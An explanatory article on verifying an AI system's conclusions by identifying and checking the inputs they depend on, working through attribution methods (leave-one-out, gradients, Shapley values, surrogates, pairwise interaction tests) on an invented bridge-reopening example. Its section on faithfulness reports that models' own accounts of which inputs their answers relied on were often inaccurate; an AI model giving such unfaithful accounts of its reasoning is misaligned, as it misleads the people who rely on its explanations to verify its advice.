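# Which Data Points an AI's Reasoning Depends On: The Limits of Interpretability for Safety Verification

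## Checking a conclusion by checking what it rests on

Verification through inputs means deciding whether to rely on a conclusion by checking the information behind it. An auditor who doubts a company's profit figure checks whether the invoices and bank statements behind it are genuine. Someone who gets a conclusion from an AI system can likewise try to find and check the documents, readings and remembered facts it rests on. This approach is most useful when the conclusion itself is hard to test. For example, the only direct test of advice to reopen a damaged bridge is to let traffic back onto it.

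The auditor knows from the rules of accounting which documents bear on the profit, but the verifier of an AI system has to find out which data points matter. A *data point* is any unit of information that a model's output may depend on. The verifier needs a list of the *critical inputs*, which are the data points whose falsity or absence, alone or together with others, would change the conclusion. Because data points can change the conclusion in combination, the verifier also needs a list of the *coupling* between them, meaning the connections that can make checking them one at a time misleading. The verifier could do without both lists by checking everything, but a model's input can run to hundreds of pages, and nobody can check all the text the model learned from.

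The word *verification* has other uses in AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, defines it as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. That definition applies to a whole system, whereas verification through inputs concerns one conclusion on one occasion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof, from a looser sense in which people use evidence to assess how likely a falsifiable claim is to be true.

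Checking inputs is mostly verification in the looser sense, and it involves two claims. The first is that the data are true, which inspectors and auditors have long practice in checking. The second is that the model's conclusion depends on these data, combined in this way, and most of the difficulty is in establishing this. Even if both claims hold, the model can reach a bad conclusion from true data through a bad inference, so checking each premise does not verify the conclusion.

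### Where the data points sit

Data points are in three places. The most obvious is the model's input, such as the question, attached files, sensor readings and search results. The verifier can often obtain all of it.

Data points can also come from the model's written reasoning. Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. A statement in the chain of thought counts as a data point because the rest of the answer may build on it. The statement can be false even when everything in the input is true. For example, if a model copies a 30-tonne load limit into its reasoning as 40 tonnes, it creates a false data point that isn't in any input file.

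The last place is the training set, the examples the model learned from. Suppose that advice on a bridge depends on how quickly a certain steel fatigues, and no attached file gives the figure. The model supplies it anyway, from text it processed months earlier. The verifier usually can't check that text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property, but withholding this information can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

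Researchers have tended to study these places separately. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes several lines of work as forms of *attribution*, in which researchers score how much some item contributed to a given output. Feature attribution scores pieces of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores parts of the model itself. A verifier could not check those parts against the world, because they are machinery. Written reasoning fits the scheme as a kind of input, since a model uses the text it has already produced to compute the next word.

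### How data points are coupled

*Synergy* means that two data points together have an effect that neither has alone. A bank's safe-deposit box, for example, opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key. *Redundancy* means that either of two data points is enough to produce an effect, so removing one changes nothing. Someone with a spare house key can lose one key and still get in. Data points have a *shared source* when they can be wrong together because they come from the same instrument, document or author. Two newspapers that print the same casualty figure don't independently confirm it if both copied it from one press release.

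The first two terms have an exact form in information theory. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, asked how much two signals reveal about some third quantity, and split the total into four parts:

total information = unique to signal 1 + unique to signal 2 + redundant + synergistic

Two copies of the same fact are pure redundancy. Their example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or, which is how a staircase light with a switch at each end works. If you know the wiring, you can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but the position of one alone gives you no information about it.

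Most pairs of records combine redundancy and synergy. Suppose a theft has three equally likely suspects, and one witness can tell only whether it was Carol and another only whether it was Bob. Williams and Beer work through an example with the same structure. Together the witnesses identify the thief, which takes about 1.58 bits of information. By the Williams and Beer measure, about 0.58 of a bit is redundant, because either witness alone rules out at least one suspect. Each witness adds a third of a bit that the other lacks. The last third of a bit is synergy, because only the two together can establish that it was the third suspect. An older measure, interaction information, equals synergy minus redundancy when there are two signals. Here it is about minus a quarter of a bit, which doesn't show that there is any synergy. A verifier who asks only whether two records are "related" can make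 the same mistake.

These quantities are averages over everything that might have happened, but a verifier has one set of records and one conclusion. The verifier needs to know what would change if a particular record, or pair of records, were false. The same vocabulary still applies to this single case.

Experiments on the model can in principle uncover synergy and redundancy, which are facts about how the output depends on the data, but a shared source is a fact about where the data came from. The model may treat two readings as separate when both come from one faulty gauge, and someone has to inspect the gauge to discover that. Shared sources matter most where there is redundancy, because two readings that can each support the conclusion look like a safety margin but provide none if they come from the same source.

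### A bridge, three records and one piece of advice

An invented case is simple enough to work through by hand. An AI assistant advises an engineer to reopen a closed bridge. It has three records: A, a strain reading, is normal; B, a calibration record, is valid; C, an inspection report, is clear. Unknown to everyone, the advice follows this rule:

reopen if (A is normal AND B is valid) OR C is clear

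The first half makes engineering sense, since a normal strain reading is of little use if the gauge is out of calibration. All three conditions hold. For simplicity, a false record counts as a missing one, though in practice it can do more harm by pushing the advice in the wrong direction.

The verifier sees the three records and the advice but not the rule. Which records need checking, and can the verifier check them separately?

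The single case the verifier has seen fits many different rules. There are 256 rules that turn three yes-or-no records into a yes-or-no decision, and 128 of them give "reopen" when all three records are good. Even if we assume that a good record never counts against reopening, 19 remain. One of these requires all three records to be good, so one bad record would change the advice. Another depends only on C, so checking A and B would be a waste of time. A third gives "reopen" whatever the records contain. Each of these rules calls for a different check.

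The true rule is awkward because it nests one kind of coupling inside another. A and B work as a pair, and that pair and C can substitute for each other. Williams and Beer's scheme includes a term for this arrangement, information available either from one variable alone or from two others together. The rule also doesn't show where the records came from. If the inspector had written report C after glancing at the same strain gauge, C would be a much weaker backup than it looks.

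### Why the verifier cannot look up the rule

The assistant runs on a language model, so no line of code states the rule. In ordinary software, a programmer would have written the rule, and the verifier could read it in the source code.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. The text is converted to numbers, which pass through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output. Training sets the weights. Software has the model predict the next word in a huge number of texts, compares each prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This first stage takes weeks or months. In later stages, developers reward answers they want and penalise those they don't.

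People write the procedure that trains a model, but they don't specify the computation it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, starts from this point. If the model contains the bridge rule at all, the rule is a pattern across a great many weights that also serve other purposes. There may be no such rule, only some computation that agrees with it in most cases. Good behaviour doesn't show which is the case, because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical outputs may run quite different computations, one using sound features and the other using brittle shortcuts.

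*Interpretability* is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. One method, input attribution, identifies which inputs matter but not how the model computes the output from them. Another, mechanistic interpretability, studies that computation by examining the model's internal parts and intervening on them to see what changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which the bridge verifier lacks, like many outsiders who use a commercial model.

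Even with full access to a model, it is hard to trace what a conclusion rests on. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers "often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output", because models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread information so widely across their units that it is difficult to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Techniques for isolating it need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Researchers have, however, traced some behaviours in some models. Bengio and colleagues' assessment draws on evidence from before December 2025, but the newer survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, still counts incompleteness and scale among the open problems.

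If an AI's reasoning is only partly understood, a verifier's list of critical inputs may have gaps, and nobody can tell where. The verifier could then confirm that every record on the list is accurate even though the conclusion depends on a false record missing from it.

An assistant asked what its advice rests on will give a fluent answer, but the answer may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the advice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes a professional who reads a model's summary of the risk that a person poses, with a justification attached. It argues that this reader cannot know whether the justification is the real basis of the assessment or a plausible story composed afterwards. That is true of someone who only reads the output, but someone who can rerun the model with parts of the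 file removed is better able to tell.

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether ten models that handle both pictures and text could tell which inputs their answers depended on. They gave each model a film's poster and plot summary and asked for the film's genres. They also asked which genres it would have named from the poster alone and from the summary alone, then ran it on each alone. In 38% of cases, neither input alone reproduced the original answer, so the answer had depended on both together. Based on the models' predictions, the figure would have been 14.3%. The predictions also attributed 48.8% of answers to the summary alone, compared with 25.5% in the actual runs.

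The models also overstated redundancy when the researchers had built it into the problems. Some network problems came both as text and as a picture with the same content. According to the models' accounts, either version alone was enough in 88.3% of cases, but the runs confirmed this in 54.6%.

The comparison is limited because the accounts and the runs came from different prompts, and because the figures compare totals and so do not show how often a model was right about a particular film. On a set of only 55 driving questions, the error about redundancy went the other way. But on all four tasks in the study, the models understated how often they needed both inputs. A bridge verifier who asked the assistant about A and B would have some reason to expect the same mistake. The study revealed this mistake with a simple experiment that removed an input, ran the model again and compared the answers.

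## Measuring one input at a time

Before trying such an experiment on the bridge file, the verifier has to decide what to compare, how much text to treat as one input, and what to put in place of the removed text. Each decision can move an input from the top of the list to the bottom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, concludes that no such method is free of assumptions.

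### What to compare

Research on language models mostly compares probabilities. From a model's next-word predictions, software can work out how probable any whole answer was. The tester keeps the original answer, removes an input and computes how probable that same answer is now. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use this measurement:

log P(original answer | the inputs that remain)

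The log-probability of the model's original answer is sensitive to small shifts, but it depends on every word of the answer, even those that don't matter. Suppose the model wrote "Reopen the bridge, Ms Okafor", and her name appears only in a cover letter. Without the letter, the probability of that exact sentence might fall from 0.5 to 0.0001, a drop of 8.5 in natural logarithms, although the model still advises reopening. Without some other document, it might fall only to 0.2, a drop of 0.9, because the most likely answer is now "Keep the bridge closed". Log-probability therefore ranks the cover letter as the more important input, although only removing the other document changes the advice.

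A verifier looking for critical inputs cares about whether removing an input flips the decision, but flips are a coarse measure. An input scores zero even if removing it lowers the probability of "reopen" from 99% to 51%. A reasonable compromise is to measure the probability of the decision, however the model words it.

A low score is hard to interpret on either measure because the model may also have the information stored in its weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual that correctly states which version of a programming library supports a certain command. If the model learned this in training, removing the manual barely changes the answer, so the manual scores near zero, just as an irrelevant page would.

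To see how much this matters, Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings that four methods produced before and after extra training put the same knowledge into a model's weights. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the overlap between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical. They count this as a failure of the methods, because the passage supports the answer in both cases. For a verifier, whether it is a failure depends on the question being asked. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, leaving it out doesn't matter, but a false version of the passage might still change the answer.

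### How much to remove

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a tester can remove them one at a time. The results rarely help a verifier. For example, removing "no" from a report that reads "no cracks found" reverses its meaning, while removing "found" barely changes it. Neither test shows what the model's advice would be without the report.

Removing sentences one at a time can also rank documents differently from removing whole documents. Suppose the report describes the girders as sound in its summary and again on page 9. Each sentence scores zero when removed alone, because the other is still there, while the report as a whole may score high. Adding up the sentence scores would then rank the report below a document that makes a minor point once.

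The choice is less obvious for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call and its result as a single unit, because together they make up one exchange with the outside world. It counts anything that came before the action as a possible cause, including the agent's own earlier messages.

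Chen and colleagues used these units to label more than 1,300 records of agents at work, so that others can test attribution methods against them. Each record has exactly one component marked as the root cause, sometimes with a chain of lesser contributors. They decided against labeling a plain set of causes because annotators would have agreed less often. That is a fair reason, but a method can then be scored as correct for naming a single root cause when two documents mattered equally and only in combination.

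A verifier does best with units that someone can check separately, such as a gauge reading or a signed report.

### What to put in its place

A model needs some input, so the tester has to decide what "absent" means. One option is to replace the missing input with values drawn at random from other cases. Another is to use only values that fit with the inputs that remain. Sarpong and Commey write the two options as

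replace: v(S) = average of f(inputs in S as they are, the others drawn from a reference set)

infer: v(S) = average of f(all inputs), over cases where the inputs in S are as they are

Here f is the model's output and S is the set of inputs that stay. "Replace" and "infer" agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. Suppose two newspapers always print the same casualty figure, which is equally likely to be high or low, and a model reads only the first newspaper and outputs 1 if the figure is high. Today both print a high figure, and the tester keeps only the second newspaper. Under "replace", the average output is 0.5, the same as with no newspaper at all, so the second newspaper gets no credit. Under "infer", the average is 1, because a high figure in the second newspaper implies a high figure in the first. A verifier who wants to know which inputs the model used should choose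 "replace".

The drawback of "replace" is that it creates inputs that never occur, such as two newspapers that disagree. A model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones. If a tester deletes an inspection report but leaves a letter that begins "As the attached report shows", the model may refuse to advise because the file looks incomplete. The score then reflects the gap as well as the lost information. Blanking out single words causes the same problem because the remaining text is no longer normal English.

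Researchers can delete part of a prompt in two ways. They can remove the text itself, which shifts the position of everything after it. Liaw and colleagues instead switch off the model's attention to that text. Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on other words as it processes each one. Switching it off leaves the remaining words in their positions, but requires access to the model's internals.

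None of these options tests what happens when a record is false. Suppose that, unlike in the simple rule, the assistant advises keeping the bridge closed whenever the inspection report mentions cracks. Deleting the report doesn't change its advice to reopen the bridge, because the strain reading and the calibration record still support reopening. Replacing the report with one that mentions cracks changes the advice to keeping the bridge closed. If the real inspector missed a crack, the verifier needs the replacement test, because it shows what the assistant would have advised if the report had been true.

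The error can also go the other way. An assistant might decline to advise without a calibration record, even though no plausible mistake in that record would change its advice. If a model already knows what a passage contains, deleting the passage may have no effect, while a false version could mislead the model. Trinh and colleagues only kept or dropped passages, so their results don't show how often this happens.

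Testing the effect of a false record takes more work than testing the effect of a missing one. A record can be wrong in many ways, and the tester has to choose which to try. The false version also has to fit the rest of the file, or the model's answer will partly be a response to the contradiction.

### Leave-one-out

Once these choices are in place, the basic calculation is short. The *leave-one-out effect* of input i is

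LOO(i) = f(all inputs) − f(all inputs except i)

In the bridge example, let f be 1 if the advice is "reopen" and 0 otherwise. The rule was to reopen if A (the strain reading) and B (the calibration record) are both good, or if C (the inspection report) is good. With all three records, f is 1. Removing only A or only B leaves f at 1 because C is enough. Removing only C also leaves f at 1 because A and B together are enough. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

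The advice still depends entirely on these records, because the rule doesn't give "reopen" if all of them are removed. Since every input scores zero, a verifier who checked only the inputs with non-zero scores would check none of them.

Removing all three records together, which takes one more run, changes f by 1, but the single effects add up to 0. When these two figures differ, some of the inputs must be coupled. Matching figures don't rule out coupling, because redundancy among some inputs can cancel synergy among others.

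Trinh and colleagues measured redundancy of this kind in real prompts. They used TokenShapley to pick the most important passage for Llama 3. Given only that passage, the model recovered 46% of the accuracy it gained from the full set of passages. When they removed only that passage, the model lost just 6% of the gain. The other passages evidently supplied much of the same information.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

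Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each input. A *gradient* needs far less computing, because software can calculate it for all inputs in one backward pass through the model. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes very slightly. Words can't change slightly, so software calculates the gradient for the numbers that represent them inside the model.

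To apply this to the bridge, let a, b and c run from 0 (record absent) to 1 (record present). This formula agrees with the rule whenever each record is fully present or fully absent:

f(a, b, c) = ab + c − abc

Its gradient is b(1 − c) with respect to A, a(1 − c) with respect to B and 1 − ab with respect to C. When all three records are present, each of these is zero, so gradients miss the redundancy just as leave-one-out does.

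*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradients reliably show whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change in an input. But this result doesn't cover a report that says "clear" when it should have said "cracked", because correcting that error is not a small change.

*Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input chosen to stand for "no information", and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

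IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

In the bridge example, the baseline is an empty file. At each point on the path, a, b and c all equal t. The gradient for A is t − t², which averages 1/6 as t goes from 0 to 1. B also gets 1/6. The gradient for C is 1 − t², which averages 2/3. The three scores add up to 1, the full difference between having the file and not having it.

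The scores depend on how the formula behaves at points that don't matter to the verifier. The formula a²b + c − a²bc matches the rule equally well, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, but Integrated Gradients now gives 1/6 to A, 1/12 to B and 3/4 to C. The two formulas differ only when a record is partly present, which never happens. The same problem arises with language models, because a point halfway between a word's numbers and a blank's numbers usually corresponds to no word.

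The choice of baseline also affects the results. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines, one with every feature set to zero and one with every feature set to its minimum, and zero was generally worse. They point out that nobody could have known this in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Applied to a model, it adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when each one arrives:

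φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and n is the number of inputs.

Three records can arrive in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the advice changes to "reopen" when B arrives, so B gets the credit. In the order B, A, C, A gets the credit. In the other four orders, C arrives before A and B are both present, so C gets the credit. The *Shapley values* of A, B and C are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

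These values are much better than three zeros because they show that all three records play some part. However, they are easy to misread as the probability that the advice would change if a record were missing. Removing C alone would not change the advice, even though its value is 2/3, because the value is an average over partial files, most of which never existed.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it uses the model's output on every subset of the inputs. Three records have 8 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. SHAP, the best-known family of programs for this purpose, usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

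### Linear surrogates for long contexts

A prompt may contain hundreds of sentences, too many for exact Shapley values. *ContextCite* (2024) instead fits a simple *surrogate*, a weighted sum that imitates how the model responds to removals. *AttriBoT* (2024), which offers a faster way to approximate leave-one-out effects, describes the procedure:

1. Split the context into pieces, called sources.
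2. Make a series of random masks, each of which keeps some sources and drops the others.
3. Run the model once per mask and record how the probability of the original response changes.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the change from the mask.
5. Use each source's weight as its attribution score.

The fit minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

average of (τ − w₀ − Σ wⱼvⱼ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

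vⱼ is 1 if the mask keeps source j and 0 if the mask drops it, and wⱼ is the source's weight. The LASSO penalty λ pushes small weights to exactly zero. The target τ is the probability p converted to the scale log(p / (1 − p)). *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this scale suits a weighted sum better than a probability between 0 and 1 because it has no upper or lower limit.

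The choice of scale can't change how leave-one-out ranks the inputs, because every removal starts from the same value. Surrogates and Shapley values average over many starting points, so their rankings can change with the scale.

LASSO can work with fewer runs than there are sources if only a few sources matter. *ContextCite* tested this condition on news summaries and question answering with Llama 3. It counted a source as relevant to a sentence if removing that source alone changed the sentence's probability at least twofold. This criterion misses redundant sources, so the answers may have depended on more sources than it counted.

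On the bridge, an ordinary fit to all eight subsets, without the penalty and with f itself as the target, gives weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The surrogate predicts 1.25 for the full file and 0.5 for the file without C, but the true value is 1 in both cases. Such errors are a warning, because if a surrogate predicts the effect of new removals badly, its weights are not a good guide to the model.

The penalty can make this problem worse by removing records from the list. With the LASSO program that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses, a setting of 0.0625 would reduce the weights of A and B to zero and leave only C. The paper's own setting, 0.01, would keep all three here. But in a long prompt, a verifier has no simple way to tell whether the penalty dropped a source because it was irrelevant or because it mattered only in combination with others.

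Most of these methods average the same quantity, the output with a record minus the output without it. They differ in how much of the rest of the file is present. If each other record is present with probability p, the average difference is p(1 − p) for A and B, and 1 − p² for C. This gives the zeros of leave-one-out at p = 1, and the surrogate's 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 at p = 1/2. Averaging over every p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values.

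### How many runs single removals need

Leave-one-out on a prompt of n tokens takes n runs, which is impractical for very long prompts. Liaw and colleagues prove that under one assumption, which they call stability, an algorithm can estimate all n effects to within an error proportional to ε using about

√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations of the model, or n if that is smaller. The number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

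To explain stability, give each piece of text a dial w that runs from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed). The measurement becomes a function of all the dials, and near the full prompt it can be written as a sum of terms: some involve one dial, some a product of two, some a product of three, and so on. On the bridge, with the formula from before, the sum is

f = 1 − w_A w_C − w_B w_C + w_A w_B w_C

Every leave-one-out effect is zero because no term contains only one record's dial. All of the dependence is in the products of dials. Interaction measures capture these products by scoring groups of inputs.

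Stability means that the terms shrink quickly as the number of multiplied dials grows. Collect all the coefficients of the terms with r factors into T⁽ʳ⁾, and let its size be the square root of the sum of their squares. The guarantee needs

size of T⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ α / 4ʳ

for some constant α that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Complicated joint effects of many pieces of text may exist, but they must be small in total.

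The algorithm gets the one-factor terms exactly from the gradient. For the other terms, it turns all the dials in a random direction and computes how the gradient changes along the way. It repeats this in new random directions and combines the results so that the effects of other pieces tend to cancel. Finally, it picks the pieces with the largest estimated errors and measures their leave-one-out effects directly.

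Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that gets information from the model in the same form can do better by more than a constant factor. An algorithm that used the model's internal structure in some other way might beat this bound.

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215 without its constant factor. With the settings used in the proof and a 1% chance of failure, the total is about 114,000 evaluations, so the method is not guaranteed to save any evaluations on prompts of fewer than about 114,000 tokens. Proofs like this usually overstate the number needed, and the experiment used far fewer. Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's gradients.

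The experiment used one prompt and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt had 12 short news items and a question about the colour of a heat-sensitive coating, which only the seventh item answered. The researchers measured the seventh item's effect directly and applied the algorithm to the other eleven. The terms shrank as the number of factors rose from one to four, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that it may be faster to remove 12 items one by one.

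It was also an easy case for stability. The seventh item was always in the prompt and the other eleven were irrelevant to the question, which left little room for joint effects. It is not yet known whether stability holds for a file in which several documents support or qualify each other. For the bridge, leave-one-out effects would be zero even if they were measured exactly.

### Same scores, different behaviour

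Shapley values and Integrated Gradients at least gave the bridge records non-zero scores. But those scores fit more than one rule. Suppose the assistant had followed this one instead:

reopen if C is clear AND (A is normal OR B is valid)

Here a bad inspection report alone changes the advice. Under the original rule, no single bad record does.

| Method | Original rule: A, B, C | Alternative rule: A, B, C |
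|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Gradient at the full file | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from an empty file | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Linear surrogate, half the records removed | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 |

A verifier with only the Shapley values couldn't tell whether the advice would survive a mistake in the inspection report.

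Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, which covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Leave-one-out is not complete, as the bridge example shows.

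The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose two lenders' models score applicants by income, and both give 0.6 at an income of 40,000 and 0.1 at the baseline income of zero. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.5 in both models. But above 40,000, one model's output might rise while the other's falls, so an applicant can't tell from the 0.5 whether a raise would help. Conversely, changing one model's output at zero income to 0.6 reduces the attribution to zero, even though nothing changes for applicants who earn about 40,000.

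Linearity extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the case in question and any attribution score, Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model has both. It follows that anyone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours faces the limit

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Guessing by coin toss gives 1/2 for each, so their sum is 1.

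The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a continuous range around the case and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave as specified near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can be. The two bridge rules only illustrate the problem, because the theorem does not cover a record that is simply present or absent.

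The limit also concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee for someone who knows nothing else about the model, but the scores might still work well on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues studied this with small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The networks were far smaller than a language model and the features were numbers or pixels, so the results may not carry over to whole documents.

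Their remedy is to state the exact question and put it to the model by running it. To find out whether an output is sensitive to one feature, the tester tries random values of that feature and looks for a change. Such a test never raises a false alarm, and after n runs its chance of detecting a real sensitivity is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features that may change together require roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and it isn't clear what value of L to use for a language model.

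Many of a verifier's questions take less computation than that to answer. Testing whether the advice would change if the inspection report described cracks takes one run, or a few if the model's answers vary. The result is more useful than a score of 2/3, although it applies only to the version of the report that the tester wrote.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

The methods answer different questions, so they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

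Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, help to explain when this happens. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to features that never affect the output, and score the sum of two models by adding the scores for each. For a smooth model, any such method gives

score = gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

The more curved the model's response is, the larger the remainder can be. If the response is a straight line, there is no remainder, and methods with the same baseline give the same scores. In the bridge example, the gradient at the full file is zero, so the scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 are all remainder. The methods' scores can therefore differ most when inputs interact, which is also when a verifier can't rely on leave-one-out.

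Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five types of classifier on 24 datasets, mostly tables, and looked only at cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, two models' SHAP rankings of the input features had a correlation below 0.5. On a dataset used to predict reoffending, two types of model rated the same defendants high-risk, but one gave the most weight to prior convictions and the other to age.

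Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. Pairs of models built from decision trees had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 when one of the pair was a linear model. In a follow-up experiment, copies of a tree model trained with different random seeds had a reported correlation of exactly 1.000. The seeds appear to have had no effect, which would make the experiment a weak control. Neural networks, the type closest to a language model, agreed poorly even with each other, with 34.4% of pairs falling below 0.5.

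These disagreements can be accurate, because two models can give the same answer in a given case and still respond differently when an input changes. But they undermine a common way to reduce computation, which is to run the removals on a smaller model that stands in for the target. *AttriBoT* can do this, and it reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. A verifier who can't experiment on a commercial model and tests a similar open one instead also risks getting less faithful scores, even if both models advise reopening the bridge.

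## Testing whether inputs are coupled

Shapley values could not distinguish the two bridge rules, but removing records in pairs can. The test for two inputs i and j takes four runs of the model:

interaction of i and j = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here v is the model's output, and S is the set of other inputs that stay in the file for all four runs. The formula subtracts what i adds when j is absent from what i adds when j is present. A positive result indicates synergy. A negative result usually indicates redundancy, although it can also mean one input suppresses the effect of the other. If the result is zero, the two effects add up.

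Under the original rule, the assistant advises reopening if A (the strain reading) and B (the calibration record) are both good, or if C (the inspection report) is good. With C absent, A and B together give 1 and every other combination gives 0, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With C present, all four runs give 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. For A and C with B present, only the run with neither A nor C gives 0, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

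| Pair | Original rule, third record absent | Original rule, third record present | Alternative rule, third record absent | Alternative rule, third record present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A and C | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The alternative rule requires C and at least one of A and B to be good, and its signs are the reverse of the original rule's.

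The table also shows that coupling depends on what else is in the input. On the complete file, the original rule gives zero for A and B. A verifier who tested the pair only on that file might conclude that a strain reading is unrelated to the record that validates it. Their connection appears only when C is missing, and one of the verifier's concerns is that C may be false.

One response is to average the test over many contexts. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, did this with a model that controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, the arm's position and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 tasks into phases, replaced one kind of input during one phase with an uninformative substitute, and let the robot continue to the end of the task so that losing an input early could affect everything after it. About 31% of pairs of inputs from different phases had a negative interaction.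 In those pairs, the later input raised the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier input was intact and by 8.2 points when it had been replaced.

That difference is partly true by definition, because a negative interaction means that the later input adds more when the earlier one is missing. Kim and Park got better evidence by selecting pairs and then testing them again in new contexts. The synergistic pairs averaged +0.182 and the redundant ones −0.066, while the control pairs stayed near zero. The redundant pairs were also less consistent, which fits the bridge example, where a backup matters only in some versions of the file.

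Another way to use pairs is to break down a single input's score. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how much one input changes the attribution of another. Under the original bridge rule, A has a Shapley value of 1/6. Their method splits this into 0 from A alone, +1/3 from the presence of B and −1/6 from the presence of C. Under the alternative rule, the total is still 1/6, but B contributes −1/6 and C contributes +1/3.

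The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model gives "reopen" a probability of 0.5 without either of two reports, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.988 with both. The interaction is 0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5, or about −0.31, which looks like redundancy. But each report multiplies the odds by nine whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). Both results are correct. The first is negative because a probability can't rise above 1, which leaves the second report less room to raise it. A tester should choose the scale before running the test and also check whether removing both inputs changes the decision.

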